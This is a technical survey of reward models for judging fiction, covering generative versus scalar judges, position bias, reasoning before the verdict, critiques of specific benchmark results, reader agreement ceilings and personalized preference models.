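A generative reward model, unlike a scalar one, receives the prompt and both stories together and gives its verdict as text, usually the letter A or B. It can answer immediately or write an analysis first. Researchers disagree about whether the analysis improves the verdict, partly because they trained their models differently, tested them on different kinds of text and used labels from different people.

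### From two stories to a verdict

The developer puts the prompt, the two stories and an instruction into a single input. If the model answers immediately, the probability that it picks A is σ(*a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* are its logits for the tokens "A" and "B". The same formula applies to the words "correct" and "incorrect" in a correctness model.

If the model reasons first, the letter depends on the analysis *d* that it happens to write:

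$$P(\text{A}\mid x,y_A,y_B)=\sum_d P(d\mid x,y_A,y_B)\,P(\text{A}\mid x,y_A,y_B,d).$$

Once the model has written an analysis that praises story B's ending and calls story A predictable, it is almost certain to choose B. A single run therefore looks confident even if another run would produce the opposite verdict. To estimate the probability that the model prefers B, the developer has to sample several analyses and count the verdicts.

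The order of the stories can also change the verdict. Suppose one story's quality gives it a lead of 0.4 in logits, and coming first adds 0.6 to either story's logit. When the better story comes first, its lead is 1.0 and it wins with probability 0.73. When it comes second, its lead is −0.2 and it wins with probability 0.45, so the model tends to pick whichever story comes first. Averaging the better story's lead over the two orders cancels the bias and leaves 0.4, or a probability of 0.60. With a reasoning model, the developer can run both orders and treat the pair as undecided if the verdicts conflict.

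Generative models therefore take a lot of compute. Comparing every pair among four stories in both orders takes 12 runs, and 16 stories take 240, while a scalar model needs only one run per story. A generative model's verdicts may also be inconsistent. It can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is impossible if each story has a single score.

### Training the verdict and the reasoning

The simplest way to train a generative reward model is to finetune it to produce the letter of the preferred answer. The loss is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to that letter, so this is a correctness model that takes a pair of answers as input. Fein and colleagues trained the verdict-only version of their Reddit model this way.

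Another method is to train the reward model to copy a stronger model's reasoning. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) took about 8,700 preference pairs and had a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, explain why the preferred answer in each pair was better. They then finetuned their own model to reproduce the explanation followed by the verdict. When the explanation is 400 tokens long, the verdict contributes only a tiny part of the loss, so this training mostly teaches the model to write like the stronger model.

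With reinforcement learning, the model writes its own analyses. The reward is 1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The reward doesn't depend on the quality of the analysis, so a lucky guess also gets 1.

Chen and colleagues trained first by copying, then with reinforcement learning. To measure the benefit, they finetuned the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways and tested each version on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, another set of preference pairs.

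| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only, 8,700 pairs | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.6 |
| Copied reasoning, 8,700 pairs | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |
| Verdicts only, all pairs | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Copied reasoning, then reinforcement learning, all pairs | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

On the same data, reasoning raised the average by 2.6 to 3.8 points. Most of the increase came from RMB, and the difference on RewardBench was at most half a point. Training improved accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat questions, safety, and mathematics and code, but not on its easier chat questions, where accuracy was 95.8 per cent before training and 95.3 after. The same-data comparison is a fair test of reasoning, but it has little relevance to fiction.

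### WritingPreferenceBench

*Beyond Correctness* (2025, revised January 2026) makes the boldest claim for reasoning in creative writing. It introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a test with 1,200 preference pairs in English and 600 in Chinese. The pairs cover eight genres, including functional documents such as meeting minutes and product manuals as well as fiction, poetry and scripts.

Two creative-writing instructors outlined the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts, and the instructors revised them. One prompt asks for a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, now used as a cupboard. Twenty language models then wrote five answers to each prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15 per cent of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the prompt.

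Eleven expert annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the answers from 0 to 3 after eight hours of training. A 3 meant the answer was creative and good enough to publish, a 2 meant it was competent but predictable, a 1 meant it was formulaic, and a 0 meant it was fundamentally flawed or off-topic. The test included a pair of answers if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the two scores differed by at least one point, and the answers did not differ greatly in length.

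The filters were meant to remove errors and length as clues, so that only differences in taste would remain, but they only partly succeeded. The preferred English answers average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are much closer, at 962 and 792, so a minority of very long answers causes most of the gap. A model that favors longer answers would still have an advantage, and the published results don't include the obvious baseline of always choosing the longer answer. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of the pairs, nevertheless repeats the description "length-matched".

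The gaps in quality are also wide, with preferred English answers averaging 2.9 and rejected ones 1.6. The scoring guide allows a 1 for awkward word choice or for writing in the wrong language, so some pairs probably differ in basic competence as well as taste.

### Testing the headline result

*Beyond Correctness* reports 81.8 per cent accuracy for generative models that reason first, compared with 52.7 per cent for scalar models, and concludes that judging subjective quality may require reasoning. The individual results support that conclusion much less strongly.

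| Reward model | Type | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath 7B | Scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | Scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork, from Llama 8B | Scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork, from Gemma 27B | Scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1, from DeepSeek 7B | Generative | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1, from DeepSeek 14B | Generative | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1, from Qwen 7B | Generative | 81.8 | 73.3 |

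The 52.7 per cent is an average over four models and two languages, while the 81.8 per cent is one model's score in one language. The six results for the generative models, all from Chen and colleagues' RM-R1 family, average about 65 per cent, which reduces the gap from 29 points to 12. Without the best model, the generative average is about 58 per cent.

The scalar models also did better than suggested by the report, which describes them as statistically indistinguishable from chance. Guessing on 1,200 pairs would almost always score between 47 and 53 per cent, whereas RM-Mistral scored 62.6 per cent. It also matched the larger DeepSeek-based generative model's score in English and beat the smaller model's.

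Some of the scalar results look wrong. AceMath and the larger Skywork model have the same English scores in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth. Two models of different sizes from different developers are very unlikely to match this closely, so one row is probably a copying mistake. Dropping both English results would raise the scalar average to 54.7 per cent. AceMath is also an odd choice, since its developers built it to judge mathematics.

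*Beyond Correctness* also describes the models as extremely unstable across genres, with scores ranging from 18.2 to 81.8 per cent. Both extremes are for Chinese poetry, where nearly all the scores are consistent with a test of only 11 pairs. If so, the extremes would be two and nine correct answers. Random guessing would give a score at least that far from 50 per cent about once in 15 attempts, so much of the apparent instability may be chance.

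The best model's result is too high to be luck, but it needs an independent check. Its score on English scripts is 85.9 per cent, which a single run couldn't produce on the 22 or 23 pairs that the other models' scores imply. The report's discussion also puts the top bilingual reward model's accuracy at 62.5 per cent, although the Qwen-based model scores well above that in both languages.

Even if the result is right, reasoning alone can't explain it. The two smaller RM-R1 models are the same size and both reason before choosing, yet their English scores differ by 25 points. Chen and colleagues trained the Qwen-based model to copy explanations of preferences before reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek-based model had already learned to reason from about 800,000 other examples, and it went straight to reinforcement learning. The comparison also includes no generative model that gives only a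 verdict, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of putting both answers in one input.

Among the fourteen general language models tested as zero-shot judges, those that reason at length also did no better than the rest. The fourteen averaged 53.9 per cent. In English, Doubao 1.5 Pro scored 68.7 per cent without extended reasoning, while o3 scored 48.1 per cent with it.

### A reward model trained on screenwriters' choices

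In *Rewarding Creativity*, a team at Alibaba built a generative reward model for stories. The model's input contains character profiles, the plot so far, an outline of the next part and two possible continuations. Professional screenwriters chose the better continuation in more than 4,000 pairs, but didn't record their reasons.

To supply the reasons, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro analyse each pair in both orders and give a verdict each time. They kept the analysis only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's, which left about 1,400 pairs, or roughly a third. This is a low yield, since independent random guesses in each order would have kept a quarter. In a later test, Gemini agreed with screenwriters on 60 per cent of pairs. If it was equally accurate here, its verdict must have changed with the order of the stories for about half the pairs.

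The first stage of training was finetuning on these 1,400 analyses. The filter kept bad reasoning out of the data, but it also removed every pair on which Gemini and the screenwriters consistently disagreed. As a result, this stage included no examples of how a screenwriter's taste might differ from Gemini's.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The team adjusted these rewards for the model's confidence, measured by how predictable its output was compared with the rest of the batch. Confident mistakes and hesitant correct verdicts counted 1.5 times the usual amount, and confident correct verdicts counted half the usual amount, which concentrates training on what the model has not yet mastered.

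The labels for this stage included the screenwriters' choices on the pairs the filter had removed, along with labels from several language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The team kept a machine-labelled pair only if all the models agreed on it in both orders. An appendix describes the preference data only as machine annotations, so machine labels probably make up most of it. Requiring agreement makes the labels more consistent, but it favours easy pairs and teaches the reward model tastes that the labelling models share.

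The team tested the model on 500 new pairs labelled by screenwriters.

| Model | Agreement with screenwriters (%) |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model, 32B | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, zero-shot | 60.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, zero-shot | 62.0 |
| Generative model, 32B, copied reasoning only | 63.1 |
| Generative model, 32B, after reinforcement learning | 68.3 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the fully trained model is clearly better than Gemini and probably better than Claude. Reinforcement learning also improved the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, by 6.3 and 4.9 points. Whether 68.3 per cent is a good score depends on how often two screenwriters agree. If they agree no more often than InstructGPT's labellers did, about 73 per cent of the time, the model has little room to improve.

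The Bradley-Terry model's 54.1 per cent is barely distinguishable from guessing. Fein and colleagues trained one on far more pairs of stories, and it did much better at predicting Reddit votes. The team attributes its generative model's advantage over the 54.1 per cent model to explicit reasoning, but it reports no results for a generative model that gives only a verdict. As with WritingPreferenceBench, the benefit could come partly from comparing the stories side by side.

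The team then used the reward model to train a story writer, starting from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. They first trained this model on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text, then finetuned it on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels. During reinforcement learning, they picked a reference story at random from each group written for the same prompt. Every other story in the group got a reward of 1 if the reward model preferred it to the reference and −1 if it didn't. This avoids comparing every pair but loses information. If the reference is the best or worst of eight stories, which should happen a quarter of the time, the other seven all get the same reward.

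On 300 new prompts, human annotators preferred the trained writer's story 72.4 per cent of the time and the finetuned model's 17.5 per cent, with the rest tied. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the trained writer won 59.1 per cent and lost 25.4 per cent. To measure the reward model's contribution, the team trained another writer the same way but with the Bradley-Terry rewards. The writer trained with the generative rewards won 62.7 per cent of the comparisons. This shows that a better reward model led to better stories, but the Bradley-Terry model was such a weak baseline that we can learn little about reasoning from the result.

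### Judging against written criteria

A developer can leave the analysis unstructured or require the model to judge each answer against a list of criteria. Chen and colleagues prompt the model to write its own criteria for a chat question, weight them and justify the choice before it compares the answers. For a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, the model gave accuracy a weight of 40 per cent, comprehensiveness 30, clarity 20 and helpfulness 10. It then chose the more accurate answer. A version trained only with reinforcement learning chose the other answer, largely because its list of symptoms was clear and comprehensive.

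Criteria make a judgement easier to inspect, but the weights given to them can decide the result. Suppose a model scores two stories about the brothers and the boat on four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 40% | 8 | 5 |
| Characters | 30% | 5 | 8 |
| Prose | 20% | 6 | 7 |
| Fit with the prompt | 10% | 9 | 9 |

Story A wins by 6.8 to 6.7. Swapping the weights for originality and characters would make story B win by 7.0 to 6.5. A reader who prefers B might agree with every score in the table and object only to the weights. Training on people's verdicts can partly correct this, because it favours the criteria and weights that lead to the choices people made.

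Some developers write one list of criteria for all stories. For a test called FictionBench, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the judge a list that includes originality, coherence, plot and avoiding clichés, along with a reminder that longer and more complicated stories aren't necessarily better. The last item is "overall preference", which lets the judge consider qualities the list omits. *UniCreative* instead uses a reward model that writes new criteria for each prompt and compares two answers. The paper argues that comparisons reduce the bias towards long answers.

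Scoring one answer at a time takes less compute, but the standard can again drift from one answer to the next. The prompt published with *Writer-R1* (2026) describes what earns a score in each range for every criterion, which should steady the standard somewhat. The model gives each criterion a whole-number score and comments on strengths and possible improvements.

A criterion missing from a judge's list can matter more than the ones on it. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the judge decides whether each of two answers passes each criterion and which is better on it, then chooses an overall winner. Its prompt instructs it to ignore length, polish and writing style unless a criterion mentions them. That is sensible for an essay on the Corn Laws, but if a list for fiction omitted style, the judge would have to ignore most of what the professional writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study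 corrected.

Accuracy figures for criteria-based judging can also be misleadingly high. In *R2-Write* (2026), experts reviewed three language models' evaluations of 50 creative-writing answers and endorsed an average of 89.3 per cent. That figure is not directly comparable with the 68.3 per cent in *Rewarding Creativity*, where screenwriters chose without seeing a model's verdict. The experts in *R2-Write* only decided whether they agreed with a score and its main justifications. Someone may accept a 7 that they would not have given themselves, just as annotators may confirm a suggested ranking too readily.

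The criteria may also not determine the verdict. Reinforcement learning rewards only the final letter, and Yu and colleagues found that rewarding only the final answer can leave written reasoning with little influence on it. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, adding a request for criteria (or, in mathematics and code, for the model's own solution) to reinforcement learning raised the RewardBench score by only 0.6 points.

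### Why studies disagree about reasoning

Reasoning helps most when the judge has something to work out, such as a calculation it can repeat to find an error. *Libra* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 3,740 solutions to 204 difficult mathematics problems, half of the solutions being correct. Existing models that reasoned at length were right 73.7 to 78.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 to 69.1 per cent for those that didn't. In *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026), reasoning also improved judgements that required checking, but it made little difference to simple factual ones and sometimes made a judgement worse by introducing irrelevant considerations.

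A judge can check some things in a story, such as whether a father who dies on the first page speaks on the third. But much of what makes readers prefer one ending to another can't be worked out step by step. A long analysis may give too much weight to the faults that are easiest to describe.

Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, tested this on yes-or-no judgements from Netflix, where people had labelled queries and generated responses for sensitivity and quality. The labels depend on opinion, although the texts aren't stories. The researchers measured accuracy with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives "yes" and "no" cases equal importance. On three of the four tasks, a leading general-purpose model scored slightly lower when asked to reason. On one of them, its score fell from 0.901 to 0.887. Taking a majority vote over eight answers widened the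 gap on another task, where the score was 0.690 without reasoning and 0.574 with it.

The effect also depended on the model. Reasoning helped Mistral 7B on all four tasks, but it helped Qwen2.5 7B on two and hurt it on the other two. Dong and colleagues suggest that Qwen's strong mathematical training gives it a rigid reasoning style poorly suited to subjective questions. This might also explain why the DeepSeek-based models did worse than the Qwen-based one on WritingPreferenceBench, though two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general rule.

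A model that learns only by copying its teacher's reasoning may not get far beyond the teacher, as with the model that Fein and colleagues trained on GPT-4.1's explanations. In *Rewarding Creativity*, the teacher agreed with screenwriters 60 per cent of the time, and the largest model reached 63.1 per cent after copying. It clearly passed its teacher only after reinforcement learning on the verdicts, which raised its agreement to 68.3 per cent.

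However, reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve the reasoning. When Dong and colleagues rewarded Qwen only for correct labels on one task, its analyses shrank from about 300 tokens to 170 and its macro-F1 fell from 0.805 to 0.749. Rewarding length regardless of correctness made the model write nonsense until it reached the length limit. Adding a bonus for longer analyses, up to a target of about 1,000 tokens, only when the label was correct raised macro-F1 to 0.851.

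The source of the labels can matter as much as any of this. DeepSeek-R1, which always reasons first, agreed with Reddit votes on 71 per cent of pairs but with WritingPreferenceBench's English annotators on only 49 per cent. OpenAI's o3 was the best zero-shot judge in Chakrabarty and colleagues' test, at 64 per cent, but agreed with WritingPreferenceBench's Chinese annotators on only 42 per cent. Over 600 pairs, that is too far below half to be random error, so either o3's preferences or the way it was tested systematically favoured the texts the annotators rejected. The tests used different texts as well as different labellers, so these comparisons can't show how much each contributed.

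Dong and colleagues varied only the reasoner's point of view, having one model reason as each of 1,500 invented people and comparing its answers with the same human labels. On one sensitivity task, macro-F1 ranged from 0.416 for the worst persona to 0.792 for the best. The best score out of 1,500 will be partly luck, but the range suggests that reasoning helps only when it resembles the thinking of the people who supplied the labels. A judge of fiction that reasons like a screenwriter may therefore predict screenwriters' choices well but Reddit votes badly. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares verdict-only and reasoning judges of fiction by how well they serve as training signals for a policy, rather than by their accuracy on pairs.

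## What one score hides when readers disagree

Most reward models for fiction give a story the same score regardless of who will read it. This does little harm if readers disagree only at random. But if they want different things from a story, the score is a compromise between them, and the training method determines that compromise even if the developer never thinks about it.

### Carelessness, standards and taste

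Suppose two readers disagree about two of the stories about the brothers and the boat. One of them may have clicked without reading. They may have applied different standards, one judging the plot and the other the sentences. Or they may have different tastes, as when both care most about the ending but only one likes it sad.

A developer can throw out careless answers and write clearer instructions to bring readers' standards closer together. When readers differ in taste, neither is wrong, unlike someone who mislabels a factual answer.

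Carelessness is the easiest cause of disagreement to detect. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each choose one passage from each of 100 pairs. The passages were 150 words long and came mostly from novels, poems and Reddit stories. Two of the first 15 recruits spent less than ten seconds on a pair, too little time to read both passages at even 1,800 words a minute. Chung and colleagues dropped both recruits and added attention checks, which one of the next 48 people failed.

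Uneven attention is harder to remove. Suppose attentive readers' choices put story A ahead of B by 1 and B ahead of C by 1, so A should lead C by 2. If readers are tired and half as attentive when they compare A with C, that lead shrinks to 1, and no set of scores can match all three leads. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that scores can match the leads exactly only if the leads around every loop of comparisons, such as A to B to C and back to A, add up to zero. Inattentive readers may also fall back on a habit, such as choosing the more familiar format. A score can fit that habit perfectly, so the model learns it as a preference.

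Readers can apply the same rubric differently. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers graded Korean essays with a shared rubric. All three gave every language model a higher average total than the students, but they agreed less about natural phrasing and creativity than about the totals. On one criterion, one reader scored every model above the students, while another scored every model below them.

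### How often readers agree

With the careless readers excluded, the average Fleiss' kappa in Chung and colleagues' data was 0.14. Across the groups of three readers who judged the same pairs, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.38. If readers choose each side about equally often, kappa is 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the share of pairs on which two readers agree. A kappa of 0.14 therefore means two readers agree about 57 per cent of the time.

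This limits how often any shared score can match a reader's choice. Suppose a fraction *q* of readers prefer the more popular story in every pair. Two random readers agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which makes kappa equal to (2*q* − 1)². The best a shared score can do is to pick the popular story every time, and a new reader will then agree with probability

$$q=\frac{1+\sqrt{\kappa}}{2}.$$

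With a kappa of 0.14, the ceiling is 69 per cent if every pair divides readers to the same degree, and lower if some pairs divide them more than others. In the extreme case, readers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the ceiling falls to (1 + κ)/2, or 57 per cent.

A reward model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, so the highest agreement a model could reach with them is between 73 and 84 per cent. Its reward model reached 72.4 per cent, so it may have had more room to improve than the comparison with 73 per cent suggests.

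| Readers and texts | Two readers agree (%) | Ceiling for a shared score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lay readers, human and AI excerpts | 54 | 54–64 |
| 60 readers, short literary passages | 57 | 57–69 |
| Readers with creative-writing degrees, human and AI excerpts | 71 | 71–82 |
| Experts, stories from a trained and an untrained model | 77–85 | 77–92 |

The first and third rows come from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), a study of human and AI prose. The 71 per cent figure is based on two readers agreeing half the time by chance. If the kappa allows for these readers' general preference for human prose, the figure is nearer 77 per cent. The last row comes from *Rubric Curriculum RL*, where experts compared a model trained to write stories with the small model it started from. Readers agree more often when one story is clearly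 better.

These ceilings apply to predicting one reader's choice. Labels that combine many people's choices are easier to predict, but a model that picked the majority's favourite in every pair could still disagree with 31 per cent of readers. The 78 per cent agreement with Reddit votes that Fein and colleagues reported therefore does not estimate how often a single reader would agree with the model. WritingPreferenceBench also has a higher ceiling because it leaves out disputed pairs.

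Accuracy can also be low when people agree. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested about 1,200 concepts by having one language model label texts and another infer the rule from the labels. They then checked whether the inferred rule and the original gave the same labels to new texts. Models could convey whether a joke ends in surprise, but comic voice seemed likely to remain difficult even for larger models. People agreed moderately or well on 76 per cent of the concepts the models struggled with.

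### Experts and lay readers

Chakrabarty and colleagues asked AI models and writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated lay readers compared the human and AI versions without knowing which was which. The models first worked from a prompt with examples. In a second condition, the researchers finetuned ChatGPT on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

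| AI excerpts and question | MFA readers choosing AI (%) | Lay readers choosing AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, better writing | 27 | 57 |
| Prompted, closer to the author's style | 29 | 51 |
| Finetuned, better writing | 58 | 70 |
| Finetuned, closer to the author's style | 74 | 80 |

The figures for prompted excerpts are converted from the published odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. The MFA readers chose the human excerpt a little under three times as often as the AI one. Chakrabarty and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 0.13 and describe it as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing, but that ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the odds.

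The two groups still gave opposite verdicts on the quality of prompted AI prose, so the scores from a reward model trained on both would depend on how many judgements came from each group. With these percentages, the model would score the AI excerpts higher unless MFA readers supplied at least a quarter of the judgements.

Finetuning removed much of what the MFA readers disliked. The AI-text detector Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 per cent of the finetuned ones. Before finetuning, MFA readers were less likely to choose excerpts that Pangram scored as more machine-like, while lay readers' choices hardly varied with the score. The density of clichés and similar stylistic features explained only about 16 per cent of the effect on MFA readers, so they seem to have noticed other things too.

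The MFA readers also wrote the human excerpts. They never judged their own, but they may have shared training and standards with the writers they preferred. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, so the readers' judgment of prompted prose may not hold for current models.

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) looked for the standards behind such differences in five existing datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes of emotion, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences from them. The readers fell into two groups. One group, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how a story developed its themes and how its emotions changed.

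However, none of the five datasets had lay readers and professional critics judge the same stories. For example, business students rated film synopses on a seven-point scale, while critics answered 14 yes-or-no questions about stories from *The New Yorker* and AI imitations. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the texts and the rating forms. Chakrabarty and colleagues' design avoids this problem, so their study is better evidence that expert and lay standards differ.

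### Mild majorities and strong minorities

Suppose 60 per cent of readers mildly prefer story A, by 1 unit of satisfaction, and 40 per cent strongly prefer B, by 3 units. If everyone chooses the story they prefer, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when A leads by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. But average satisfaction favours B, because

$$0.6\times 1-0.4\times 3=-0.6.$$

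The comparisons record how many readers prefer each story, but not how strongly. The result depends on readers always choosing the story they prefer. If each reader instead followed the Bradley-Terry model, readers who mildly prefer A would choose B 27 per cent of the time, while B's supporters would almost never choose A. A would then win only 46 per cent of comparisons, and B's score would be 0.17 higher than A's.

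Asking readers how strongly they prefer a response can recover some of the lost information, but Lambert points out that developers often reduce such answers to a plain choice before training. If the developer multiplies each reader's loss by the strength of the preference, B scores higher by log 2, or about 0.69. This works only if different readers mean the same thing by "much better", and it gives extra influence to anyone who exaggerates.

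### What the pooled score adds up to

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens with more than two answers. They proved that training on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that in this setting is the average probability of an answer beating the others:

$$\mathrm{BC}(y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y'}P(y\succ y').$$

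Here *n* is the number of answers. The theorem assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. It also assumes that each answer's score can take any value, with a penalty on large scores to stop unanimous pairs from pushing scores apart forever. Real reward models have limited data and use one network to score every story, so these models follow the rule only approximately. The theorem guarantees the order of the scores but not the distances between them.

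A story's Borda count depends on which other stories it is compared with. Suppose the policy also writes story C, a slightly weaker near-copy of B. The 60 per cent who prefer A rank the stories A, B, C, and the 40 per cent who prefer B rank them B, C, A. A still gets 60 per cent of the vote against each of the others, so its average is 0.60. B gets 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, so its average is (0.40 + 1.00)/2, or 0.70. B now has the highest score, although readers' preferences between A and B haven't changed.

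Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the pooled score ranks stories in the same order as average satisfaction if readers' departures from the average follow the same distribution for every story and are independent between stories. Some unusual distributions are exceptions. A quiet, competent story and a strange one that some readers love and others hate would probably break this condition. In general, no method can recover average satisfaction from choices alone, even with unlimited data.

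### Three stories that beat each other

Sometimes no set of scores can reproduce the majority's choices. Suppose three readers rank three stories as follows:

| Reader | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Readers 1 and 3 prefer story A to B, readers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and readers 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so each pair splits two votes to one. No set of scores can match these votes, because A would have to score above B, B above C and C above A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three stories the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although each reader has a clear favourite. As *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, a group's preferences can form such a cycle even if each person's preferences are consistent.

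Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that a score can represent the majority's preferences only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also showed that, with at least three labellers and a broad class of random rankings, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

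This is less of a problem for a reader with only four stories. If three readers rank three stories at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18, and shared tastes make cycles rarer. A cycle is much more likely among hundreds of stories, but it may involve only mediocre ones that best-of-*n* would never select.

### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with a distribution of scores. In one version, the model gives each story a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts that A will beat B with probability

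$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ warns that something missing from the input, such as the reader's identity, affects how people judge the story.

They tested the idea on chatbot data in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The text could explain 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, but only 53% for the combined data. The drop revealed the mixture, even though the model had no record of which question each labeller had answered.

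The spread can also guide the choice between replies. The researchers ranked replies by the 1st percentile of each distribution, to avoid any that would be terrible by one of the two standards. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25 per cent of the time. With the 1st-percentile ranking, the best model that predicted a spread did so 13 per cent of the time. Without that ranking, the models that predicted a spread did worse than the ordinary model, at 31 and 32 per cent.

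Choosing the response with the highest 1st percentile score makes sense for safety but is a poor rule for fiction. A story with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 has a 1st percentile of about −6. A duller story with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a 1st percentile of about −0.7, so the rule chooses the duller story. The standard deviation also doesn't show which readers would like the riskier story, and careless labels can increase it just as divided taste does. A reward model that predicts a mean and standard deviation can't represent a cycle of majority preferences either, because the story with the higher mean always wins the majority.

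### Models for groups and single readers

The developer can instead train a separate score for each group or person. Finding the groups afterwards is difficult if the data doesn't record who made each choice. Suppose half the readers rank three stories A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. Full rankings would distinguish the two cases, because nobody puts B first in the first case, but a third of readers do in the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that separate pairs can't identify hidden types of labeller, while rankings of three or more answers can help. Recording labellers' identities also helps, because several choices by one person together reveal part of their ranking.

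Chung and colleagues finetuned ModernBERT-Large, the small model also used for the edit-trained reward model, on 90 choices by one reader and tested it on that reader's other 10. On average, it predicted those choices correctly 75.8 per cent of the time. A model trained on majority votes from all readers predicted new majority votes correctly 67.7 per cent of the time.

The personal models' accuracy of 75.8 per cent is inflated, because the researchers trained for ten epochs and reported the one with the best test accuracy. If they chose the epoch separately for each ten-pair test, ten independent rounds of random guessing would average 74 per cent by the same method. Successive epochs are far from independent, so the real inflation is smaller. It still favours the personal models, because each test of the pooled model had about 200 pairs, and choosing the best epoch raises accuracy less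 on a larger test. So although 75.8 per cent is above the 69 per cent ceiling for any shared score, it doesn't by itself show that individual tastes are stable and learnable. The claim that 15 choices are enough for about 70 per cent accuracy has the same weakness.

Logistic regression on numerical representations of the passages gives more reliable evidence because it involved no choice of epoch. It was less accurate than the finetuned model but more accurate than frontier language models, which were right 55 to 56 per cent of the time when given five of the reader's choices as examples. Some personal taste therefore seems learnable, though the study leaves uncertain how much.

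Ninety choices are a lot to ask of a new user. In *Rushes*, by Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026), 8,167 people playing interactive stories made 44,226 choices, or about five each. *P-GenRM* (2026) tries to make up for scarce data by combining a user's own preferences with those of similar groups. In a test on personalized question answering with new users, its 8-billion-parameter model averaged a rank correlation of 0.638, against 0.619 for a general model with 235 billion parameters. The individual results all match values possible when ranking just six items, and the lead amounts to one step between those values in one of three subject areas.

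Chung and colleagues found that people's descriptions of their own tastes had limited value for predicting their choices. Adding survey answers about reading habits and favourite qualities didn't necessarily improve on a model trained only on one person's choices. This is a problem for tests that replace readers with descriptions. The story judge in *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), for instance, is a language model told to read as a magazine editor who values restraint and dislikes clichés. *StoryLens* (2026) takes its reader profiles from real book reviews, which are closer to actual behaviour, but its reward still measures how well a rewritten passage fits a profile.

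### Preferences without a score

A model can also predict the winner of each pair directly, as generative reward models do. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes a cheaper method that gives each story a list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest case, story A has the numbers *a*₁ and *a*₂, story B has *b*₁ and *b*₂, and A's lead over B in logits is

$$s(A,B)=a_1b_2-a_2b_1.$$

Swapping the stories reverses the sign, as it should. If A, B and C are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 0.89, each leads the next by 0.69, which gives the two-to-one majorities in the cycle.

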